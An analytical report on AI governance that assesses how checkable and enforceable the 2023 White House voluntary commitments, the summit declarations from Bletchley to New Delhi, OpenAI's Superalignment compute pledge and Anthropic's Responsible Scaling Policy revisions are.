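Wang and colleagues accept these points. They reply that the commitments were public and prominent, that the companies say they support transparency, and that each company controls its own score by choosing what to publish. Every security indicator was met by at least one company, which suggests to them that the others could disclose more without harming themselves. Their argument is convincing for disclosing that a program exists. Anthropic earned its point on insider threats because a policy document indicated that it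 had an insider-threat program, and that tells a thief almost nothing. The argument is less convincing for disclosing how the defenses work.

The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45. The later group also had less time, but Wang and colleagues point out that both groups had at least 15 months, and suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection's score supports their view, because it signed with the first group in July 2023 and still scored only 37 percent. The other six early signatories all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 for all other signatories. Membership itself earned them two points for sharing information, but that explains only about 7 percentage points of the gap. Lack of time is a better explanation for Apple's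 score, since it signed only five months before the cutoff.

Some of the method's errors favor the companies. Meta earned two of its points with posts from 2022, before the commitments existed, one about climate research and one about a free course. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for outside red-teaming by taking part in the same public challenge. The rubric also doesn't measure whether testing was rushed. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming based on its o1 model, but it had squeezed internal testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into one week, according to a Washington Post article that Transformer cites. A whistleblower told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." The White House text sets no minimum amount of testing, so a rushed test could still have earned the point.

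The average is therefore best read as the share of promised actions that companies had publicly documented, on one reasonable interpretation of the promises. It can't show how much the commitments changed company behavior, because some companies were already doing some of what they promised. White House officials acknowledged this at the start, as KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported. The main change they claimed was that all seven companies had now agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. By the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues had found enough public evidence of outside red-teaming for four of the seven: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

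They make three recommendations:

- Commitments should specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it.
- They should fit the company, or at least its role in the industry. Promises about model weights make little sense for a firm that mostly uses other companies' models.
- They should let the public verify what happened, for instance through a report six months after signing that lists what the company did about each promise and what it would have done anyway.

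The White House had already tried the second idea in a 2024 set of commitments on sexual images made without consent, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties based on the platforms they run. These recommendations would add most of the checklist items missing from the 2023 commitments, except a consequence for failure.

### A first step with nothing to enforce it

Supporters of the commitments mainly argued that they could be put in place quickly. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, said the administration had moved fast because the technology was moving faster than anything it had seen. He called the commitments "a bridge to where we need to go". Several people told Transformer that voluntary promises are also more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see how early versions of possible rules work in practice. For example, a company can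 find out what a useful red-teaming report looks like before a law sets the format.

There is some evidence that the commitments led to further government action. The administration said that they laid the groundwork for its executive order on AI that October, according to GZERO Media's *Apple signs Joe Biden's pledge*. The White House text describes the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Paul Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, called them valuable but said they must lead to binding regulation, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

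Critics pointed out that companies faced no penalty in the meantime. Grant Fergusson, of the digital policy group EPIC, told Transformer that companies had assembled "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much follow-through. Outsiders also couldn't see the results of red-teaming or exactly what the companies had tested for. Chris Painter of METR thought society would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

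The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because few defenders thought voluntary promises would be enough for long. Their case depended on binding rules following soon.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. The commitments remained in place because they were promises by the companies and had no legal force for a new president to repeal. According to the text, companies intend them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Some states have since passed laws requiring AI companies to disclose safety information, but the text doesn't specify whether a state law would end the commitments.

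It was harder to tell whether the companies still felt bound. In early 2025 Anthropic removed several of the 2023 commitments from its website, including those on sharing information about risks and researching bias. It apparently gave no notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, and a watchdog group, The Midas Project, spotted the change. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honor the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

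Wang and colleagues singled out Anthropic's web page on its commitments for praise because it listed every promise beside the actions meant to fulfill it. In July 2026 Anthropic still published an account of how it was "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, but arranged it by area of focus, which makes individual promises from 2023 harder to trace.

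## Declarations of the international AI summits

Governments have also made promises about AI to each other. They held summits at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Each summit produced at least one joint declaration, none of which is a treaty. Most sentences in the declarations affirm, recognize or welcome something, so the comparison below uses the sentence from each summit that comes closest to a promise about AI's risks.

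### The nearest thing to a promise

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, resolved to "intensify and sustain our cooperation" on the risks of frontier AI in order to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Of the six items on the checklist, they specified who would act and little else. They were already cooperating when they wrote it, and "as appropriate" leaves each government free to decide that no action is needed. They set no deadline, measure, checker or consequence, and the only date they gave was for another meeting in 2024.

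Governments agreed to three texts in Seoul, which the Australian Government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration and an annex on safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which contains the most specific promise that governments made at any of the four summits. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The promise specifies who will act, what they will do and by when, though the words "plan" and "ambition" both weaken it. The ministers did not say who would write the proposals or who would check that they had been written.

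The UK Government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made the promise sound firmer. It said that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds" and had "committed to working with companies" on safeguards. But on safeguards, the ministers had only acknowledged "the necessity of preventing" misuse and misalignment, including by working with developers.

In a separate commitment made in Seoul, sixteen companies each promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies did not appoint an outside checker, but anyone could see whether a company had published its framework.

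The signatories of the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) wrote that they would "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". No one could tell from this wording when they had finished or whether they had stopped. They were more specific about a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, and named nine founding countries, including Kenya and Finland. But the founders had already launched it, so that sentence mostly describes something already done.

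The New Delhi text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), contains even less that can be checked. Its endorsers "recognize the development of" a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices, but none of them promises to build, fund or use it. They "take note of" most of the other initiatives. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about three pages.

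| Sentence | Actor | Act | Date | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: cooperate and "as appropriate act" | The signatories | Unspecified | None | None |
| Seoul, ministers: develop proposals for risk thresholds | 27 countries and the EU | Yes, but hedged | Before the Paris summit | None |
| Seoul, companies: publish a safety framework | 16 named companies | Yes | By the Paris summit | None, but anyone can look |
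| Paris: "keep addressing" risks to information integrity | The signatories | Unspecified | None | None |
| New Delhi: "recognize" the Trusted AI Commons | Nobody | None | None | None |

None of the five sentences sets a consequence for failure. The governments' promises about risk became more specific between Bletchley and Seoul and less specific after that. At Bletchley, countries called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of AI's potential risks and how to address them. In New Delhi, they wrote that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects remains important". The words "risk", "safety" and "governance" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration.

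The main subject had also changed from catastrophic misuse to access, skills and economic growth. The later texts name more initiatives on these subjects, including a charter, two playbooks and several sets of principles, but still require little of anyone. Hosts could be more specific about money. For example, France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion around its summit, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

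### Two refusals in Paris

Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris statement, apparently for opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security, the BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The British government said it agreed with much of the rest of the statement, and it signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

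This is close to a complaint that the statement fails the checklist, and governments rarely refuse a declaration on those grounds. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had a similar objection. CSIS reported that the institute urged countries not to sign because it found the statement extremely vague.

But vagueness can't be Britain's only reason for not signing the Paris statement. Britain had hosted and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which is no clearer on global governance, and a year after Paris it endorsed the New Delhi text, which doesn't mention governance. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the Paris statement that the government would disagree with. According to PYMNTS, a British government source told reporters that Britain objected to specific language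 it had been unable to change. That is plausible, since the Council of the European Union (2025) had sent its delegations the statement as the text "to be adopted" three days before the summit opened, on February 7.

Some also suspected that Britain had followed the United States, which Downing Street denied. The two countries made the same choice at all four summits, but four cases are too few to prove much. Baroness Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated the official explanation in a letter to a fellow peer that July. She added that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation", but gave no date.

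The United States did not give its reasons for not signing, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that the United States disliked the emphasis on multilateral action and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". If these accounts are right, no simple redraft would have satisfied both countries, because a clearer plan for global governance would have answered Britain's complaint but made the text less acceptable to the United States.

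### Ninety countries in New Delhi

A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. The official list has 90 countries, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. News reports give slightly different totals because countries kept joining. There were 88 endorsements on February 21 and 91 three days later, according to *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026).

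The American delegation had not softened its views by the New Delhi summit, where its head, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and warned other countries against "purely symbolic" international efforts (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He also criticized the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance by name. Signatories in Paris had reaffirmed their commitment to start that dialogue, but the New Delhi text does not mention it.

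In Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), researchers who attended the summit suggest that the US endorsement might show some openness to voluntary cooperation. That may be true, but an endorsement that requires nothing is weak evidence of it. China also endorsed the declaration, although TIME reported that it was "all but absent" from the summit.

### The diplomatic case for loose wording

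Diplomats often choose wording that people who disagree can all accept, which they call constructive ambiguity when they think it helps. A famous example is UN Security Council Resolution 242, which the Council adopted unanimously after the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. The English version calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Because it doesn't say "all territories" or "the territories", Israel could read it as requiring a partial withdrawal and Arab states a full one. Later peace negotiations used the resolution as a starting point, although the two sides never settled what it meant.

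A loosely worded agreement can also lead to a strict one. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments promised "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer but did not specify any cuts in the chemicals that damaged it. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of the main ones by the end of the century. The convention had given them a forum and a shared description of the problem to build on when the evidence grew stronger.

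Supporters of the Bletchley Declaration can argue that its loose wording made broad agreement easier and that it was a first step. The declaration refers to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which left signatories room to differ and helped to get the United States and China into one text about catastrophic risk. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes the summit as the start of "an iterative process of consensus-building". China then took part in the Seoul summit but signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the more specific ministerial statement, which suggests that Bletchley's loose wording did matter. China may have had other reasons for not signing, such as the Seoul leaders' pledge to promote "democratic values", a phrase that does not appear in the Bletchley text.

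Events supported the second argument for six months. The Seoul texts explicitly build on Bletchley, and the ministers tried to turn shared concern into thresholds, much as the ozone negotiators turned theirs into percentages. In Paris, governments praised both earlier summits but added no thresholds. In New Delhi, they mentioned neither summit. According to TIME, new company commitments released there also made no overt reference to the earlier summits' efforts. The wording of the governments' declaration could hardly have changed much at the meeting, because the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated nine days earlier, is almost identical to the final version.

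Loose wording therefore kept the meetings going and widened the membership, but it did not lead governments to make stricter promises. Supporters could reply that the ozone talks addressed a narrower problem and that two years is a short time. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in 2027.

### What came of the promises

Britain launched the first AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, ministers list the institute and the declaration as separate achievements. The declaration refers only to "developing relevant public sector capability". Britain could set up an institute on its own, so it would probably have done so without the declaration.

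The international network of institutes more plausibly resulted from a declaration. In the annex to the Seoul Declaration, leaders expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reports that South Korea's president used the summit to promote a Korean institute and his country's place in the network. The leaders' promise was weak because it set no date and did not define a key partner, but the network was formed. According to Brookings, the American institute was still convening it in March 2026. By then the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain's had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name days after the Paris summit.

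The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also began as a British announcement at Bletchley, under the name "State of the Science". Governments helped by giving it an audience and a timetable. The ministers at Seoul looked forward to a final version in time for the Paris summit, and the researchers published it about a week beforehand. A second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out before the New Delhi summit. Britain would probably have paid for a report like this anyway, but the Bletchley call for a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" made it easier to present as a shared international report.

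In Seoul, ministers announced an ambition to develop proposals for risk thresholds. The next declaration, in Paris, contains no thresholds and does not mention proposals for them, even though most of the countries that had announced the ambition signed the Paris statement. Officials may have drafted something in private. Since the ministers had stated only an ambition, they could say that they had broken no promise.

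The companies had the same deadline, and their actions are much easier to see. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled around the time of the Paris summit, includes policies from ten of the original 16. Three of the ten, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had frameworks before Seoul, as METR noted in 2024, so those did not result from the promise. The other seven were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI, though xAI's framework was only a draft. Most of the seven published in early February 2025, within days of the deadline. Some might have copied the leading labs eventually, but the timing suggests that the promise led them to publish when they did.

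Four more companies joined the commitments after the Seoul summit, bringing the total to 20. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had not published a qualifying framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Paris-based Mistral was also among the eight. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that METR did not count as full frameworks.

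Outsiders could name the companies that missed the deadline because the promise specified a document and a date. The promise was less precise about what the document had to contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of 12 frameworks published after the Seoul summit, found many of their commitments too vague for readers to tell whether a company had kept them.

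## Company promises with numbers and thresholds

The companies that signed in Seoul chose what to put in their own safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made promises that looked harder to back out of. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to one research problem, and Anthropic promised to stop if its models became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. Both promises seem to answer the first four questions on the six-part checklist, but OpenAI later described its promise differently and Anthropic replaced its own.

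### Twenty percent of which total?

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), contains two versions of a promise to give this work compute (computing power, mostly time on specialized chips). In the opening lines, OpenAI wrote that it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it wrote that it was dedicating the same share "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and that it expected many teams to contribute.

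OpenAI did not say how much compute it had secured, so outsiders could not calculate a fifth of it. The wording also allows very different amounts. Suppose Larkspur, the invented lab, makes the same promise. By July 2023 it has bought 100 units of computing time, which it will use at 25 units a year. It then keeps buying, and its total use doubles every year.

| Year | Total computing used | A fifth of what Larkspur had secured by July 2023, spread evenly | A fifth of everything Larkspur uses |
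|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 200 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 375 | 20 | 75 |

Both readings give the researchers 5 units in the first year, so nobody would notice a difference then. By the fourth year, the fixed 5 units are 2.5 percent of Larkspur's computing, and the other reading gives the researchers eight times as much. The words "secured to date" support the smaller figure, but anyone who remembers only "20 percent" will probably picture the larger one.

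The timing was unclear too. According to a source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the Superalignment team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If OpenAI meant the last schedule, nobody could show before July 2027 that it had broken the promise.

### What the team received

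The team didn't last that long. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller allocation in the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, OpenAI's leadership routinely refused. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one.

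Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. But Leike said publicly, after resigning in May 2024, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

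Sutskever left that same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. Safety researchers may well have more influence when they work beside the people who build the models, but after the move there was no longer a single team whose share of computing power anyone could measure.

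In July 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the promise. Their *Letter to OpenAI* (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024) described it as 20 percent of the company's computing resources for AI safety research, leaving out "secured to date". OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20 percent of its secured computing resources to AI safety over several years, that it had always meant this for the whole company, and that it was still upholding the commitment. It did not say how much it had allocated so far. Altman then posted, according to NDTV, that OpenAI was committed to "at least 20% of the computing resources" for safety efforts across the company. His wording also left out "secured", which made the promise sound bigger.

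OpenAI had a point about the teams, since it said in the 2023 announcement that it expected several to contribute. The change from "superintelligence alignment" to "AI safety" is harder to defend. In the announcement, OpenAI said the new team's work would be in addition to its existing work on making current models like ChatGPT safer. If that existing work counts toward the 20 percent, OpenAI could keep the promise while doing little new work.

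Labs can measure how much of their computing power goes to safety work. In September 2026, Anthropic said that safety work had used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Anthropic had never promised 20 percent, and one week may not be typical. The figure also leaves out the chips that serve customers. Still, it has a date and a stated total, unlike OpenAI's replies in 2024.

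### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, with stricter protection against misuse and theft at each level. When a model reached a capability threshold, the safeguards for the next level had to be ready. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not prepare adequate safeguards in time. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic said it would "not … train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The word "train" made this a demanding promise, because a company that only agrees not to release a model can still build it and use it internally.

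Anthropic described levels two and three in detail but left level four and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. To comply with the level-three rules, it developed classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the level-three safeguards in May 2025. When it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it added the safeguards as a precaution.

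The company also kept revising the policy. Some of the changes before the 2026 rewrite loosened it:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Teams were putting frequent tests ahead of thorough ones |
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided now prompts more testing, not stricter safeguards | The abilities it had first considered did not need level-three protection |
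| October 2024 | No fixed safety margin between test results and a threshold | Nobody could yet measure the margin reliably |
| March 2025 | No promise to design the next level's tests by the time it has models at the current level | Thresholds do not come in neat groups |
| May 2025 | Level-three security no longer has to stop any sophisticated insider | Few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affect the risk |

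Other changes made the policy stricter. In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and began requiring a positive case that a model was far from the thresholds.

That month Anthropic also admitted four lapses in following its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some tests without updating the policy, failed to use some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and run tests in one area that were not designed to establish the required safety margin. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. A three-day delay is trivial, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it. But in two of the four cases, the deadline and the safety margin, the company responded by loosening the rule.

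The May 2025 change is also hard for outsiders to judge. That month, Anthropic activated level-three safeguards and narrowed the list of thieves that level-three security had to stop. The reason it gave may be correct, but a company that could not meet the old standard might have made the same change and given the same reason.

### The 2026 rewrite

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. In the July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

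The July version still contains two promises to delay, but both depend on competitors. Under the first, Anthropic will delay if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. That delay ends when Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or when it no longer has a significant lead. Under the second, Anthropic will delay if it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make that argument about their own, until its precautions are as good as theirs.

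Neither promise covers the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which several labs are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic calls a version of this situation "likely enough that we want to prepare for it". It also says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but that doesn't commit it to pausing.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if careful developers pause, careless ones will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. In February Anthropic also cited ambiguous thresholds, a political climate opposed to regulation, and safeguards that no company could put in place alone. As an example of such a safeguard, it quoted a report by the research organization RAND that calls the highest standard of security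 for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's spirit.

An executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the reasoning. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old policy when making important decisions. He expects the new one to have some influence on the company, but considers flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle.

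The point about competitors is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023. It already had competitors, and it says it recognized then that no single company would probably be able to put some of the later safeguards in place alone. It hoped governments would step in by the time those safeguards were needed. If the promise to pause depended on that hope, the first version should have stated the condition, so that people who relied on the promise would know it could lapse.

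### A threshold met on expectation

The rewritten policy kept a threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic can meet it in either of two ways. The first is if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is what it calls dramatic acceleration, where Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the normal pace, automated research must plausibly be a large part of the reason, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even more acceleration.

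Doubling means packing two years of normal progress into one. In Anthropic's example, companies normally use three times as much computing each year and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. To double that pace, a company would need an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. An 18-fold gain would fall far short. Anthropic defines the normal pace as the fastest progress it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, which makes doubling it harder.

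Anthropic has had to rewrite this definition twice. In February it spoke of compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic explained that it meant progress in the models themselves. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research while something else, such as a shortage of chips, slowed it down by as much, because overall progress would not be getting faster.

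Anthropic wrote in its stock-market listing documents on November 2 that it might meet the threshold imminently, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). On November 10 it amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it had not relied on what it had observed from current models.

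If the trigger required an observed doubling, Anthropic would not yet have had to say anything. Adding "or expect" allows it to act before results confirm the doubling. Suppose AI doubles a company's pace in January, and the company needs six months of results to be sure. By July it will have made a normal year's progress, and only then would a trigger that required an observed doubling bring new safeguards into force. Anthropic told investors that its own data on the pace of progress lag, so it might recognize a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

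However, an expectation is harder to check, because outsiders with access to a company's data can confirm or dispute an observed doubling but not a forecast about models that don't exist yet. The policy also doesn't specify how confident Anthropic has to be. Two people there could disagree about whether the company "expects" a doubling if one thinks it is 40 percent likely and the other thinks it is 90 percent likely.

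The observed evidence was also strong by then. On November 5 METR, which had studied internal data for about 11 weeks, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. It believed help from AI was much of the reason, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, while the comparison in Anthropic's policy covers capabilities as a whole, so the company could accept the estimate without counting it as an observed doubling. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

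Readers could not fully check METR's work because Anthropic had redacted much of it. McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He said the review was different from the access Anthropic had pledged to give embedded outside evaluators.

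If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep better records of its AI development, do more ambitious security research and check its models' behavior more closely, but it doesn't have to pause. Its promises to delay and its duty to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that cross this threshold. On November 9, the day before the filing, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

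Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. But together they leave it unclear whether Anthropic has a highly capable model, and therefore whether the outside review is compulsory. The promise to delay when it is ahead also covers a model that it "will imminently develop", so expecting to have one soon might be enough for that promise to apply. Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no competitor was close.

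In November Anthropic told potential shareholders that it had crossed a line associated with recursive self-improvement. This may have been easier to admit because Anthropic had to do fairly little as a result. Under the old policy, it had a reason not to admit reaching a high threshold, because a pause might have followed.

### How the frameworks score

Other companies' frameworks have similar weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 assessment of 12 companies, graded each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it organizes responsibility for them. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

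Most of the companies had not stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, and most had not specified which capabilities would make them pause development. METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, but a framework can include such a condition without naming a capability that anyone could test for.

These percentages rate the written frameworks, not how well companies follow them, and they depend on the criteria used. An AI company might fairly object that engineers have decades of data on how often aircraft fail, while nobody has comparable data for advanced AI. But the lack of data is a better excuse for leaving out numbers on risk than for failing to specify when to pause.

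An outside expert can learn more by examining how a company reached a particular decision. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to decide whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 it decided that the model could not, but said that ruling it out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

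In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR noticed a mistake in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had surveyed staff who used the model, but one of them had never directly answered a key question, whether the model was less than 50 percent likely to be able to stand in for a junior colleague within three months. A grader who read only the framework could not have found this mistake, which METR expected Anthropic to correct.

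### Where each promise gave way

OpenAI's promise failed because the company had not settled which total the 20 percent referred to, who would receive it or when. This let the company redescribe the promise a year later without formally changing it. Nobody was responsible for checking the promise, which made the problem worse. An auditor who saw the computing budget each quarter would have had to ask in the autumn of 2023 what the 20 percent meant. Instead, the public learned about the shortfall from anonymous sources and from a team leader who had resigned.

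Anthropic also had trouble with definitions, but its promise to pause was clear enough that everyone could see when it was removed. The company also publishes each version of the policy with a list of changes, so amendments are easy to follow. The arrangement for changing the promise failed because it let the people whom a pause would have restrained remove the promise.

The July version of the policy leaves that power in place. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them. McCandlish is the responsible scaling officer, so he helps judge whether Anthropic has met a threshold and can also propose redefining it. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors, but the trust can't veto changes. Anthropic may publish a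 new version on the day it takes effect. An outside firm reviews the company's compliance about once a year, but it checks only procedure, so a rewrite that the board had properly approved would pass.

A policy on such a new technology has to be open to correction, and several of Anthropic's amendments were sensible. A veto for the trust, or six months' notice before Anthropic weakened any safeguard, would still allow corrections. Either would also give employees and the public time to object before the company dropped a promise. According to Infobae, Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering another update to the policy to keep people in charge of developing its most advanced models.

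## Company essays on the future of superintelligence

OpenAI and Anthropic used research announcements and policy documents to make their promises about computing power and pauses. AI executives also write essays for a wider public about what superintelligence will do for people and how their companies will bring it about. A single paragraph of these essays can contain a goal, a forecast and a principle, all in the same confident tone.

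On June 8, 2026, OpenAI published one of these essays, *Built for broad benefit*, under the names of Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It compares AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* gives the title as "Built to benefit everyone: our plan". The full title of the essay also ends with "our plan", so it is fair to ask what OpenAI plans to do.

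### Three goals and a safety sentence

Altman and Pachocki list three main goals for OpenAI. The first is to build an automated AI researcher, a system that does more and more of the research while staying accountable to people. The second is to accelerate the economy and work to share the gains. The third is to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do). Their main sentence on safety is "Powerful systems must remain safe, aligned with human intent, and subject to human control."

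| Question | Automated researcher | Faster economy | Personal AGI | Safety sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | No answer |
| What do they do? | Build it | Accelerate science, productivity and growth | Give one to each person | No answer |
| When, or on what trigger? | March 2028, hedged | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| By what measure? | "A significant fraction" of research | No answer | Everyone on Earth | No answer |
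| Who checks? | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| What follows from failure? | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |

The economy grows in most years without OpenAI's help, so the company could claim to have met the second goal after almost any year. Testing that claim would require an estimate of how much the economy would have grown without OpenAI.

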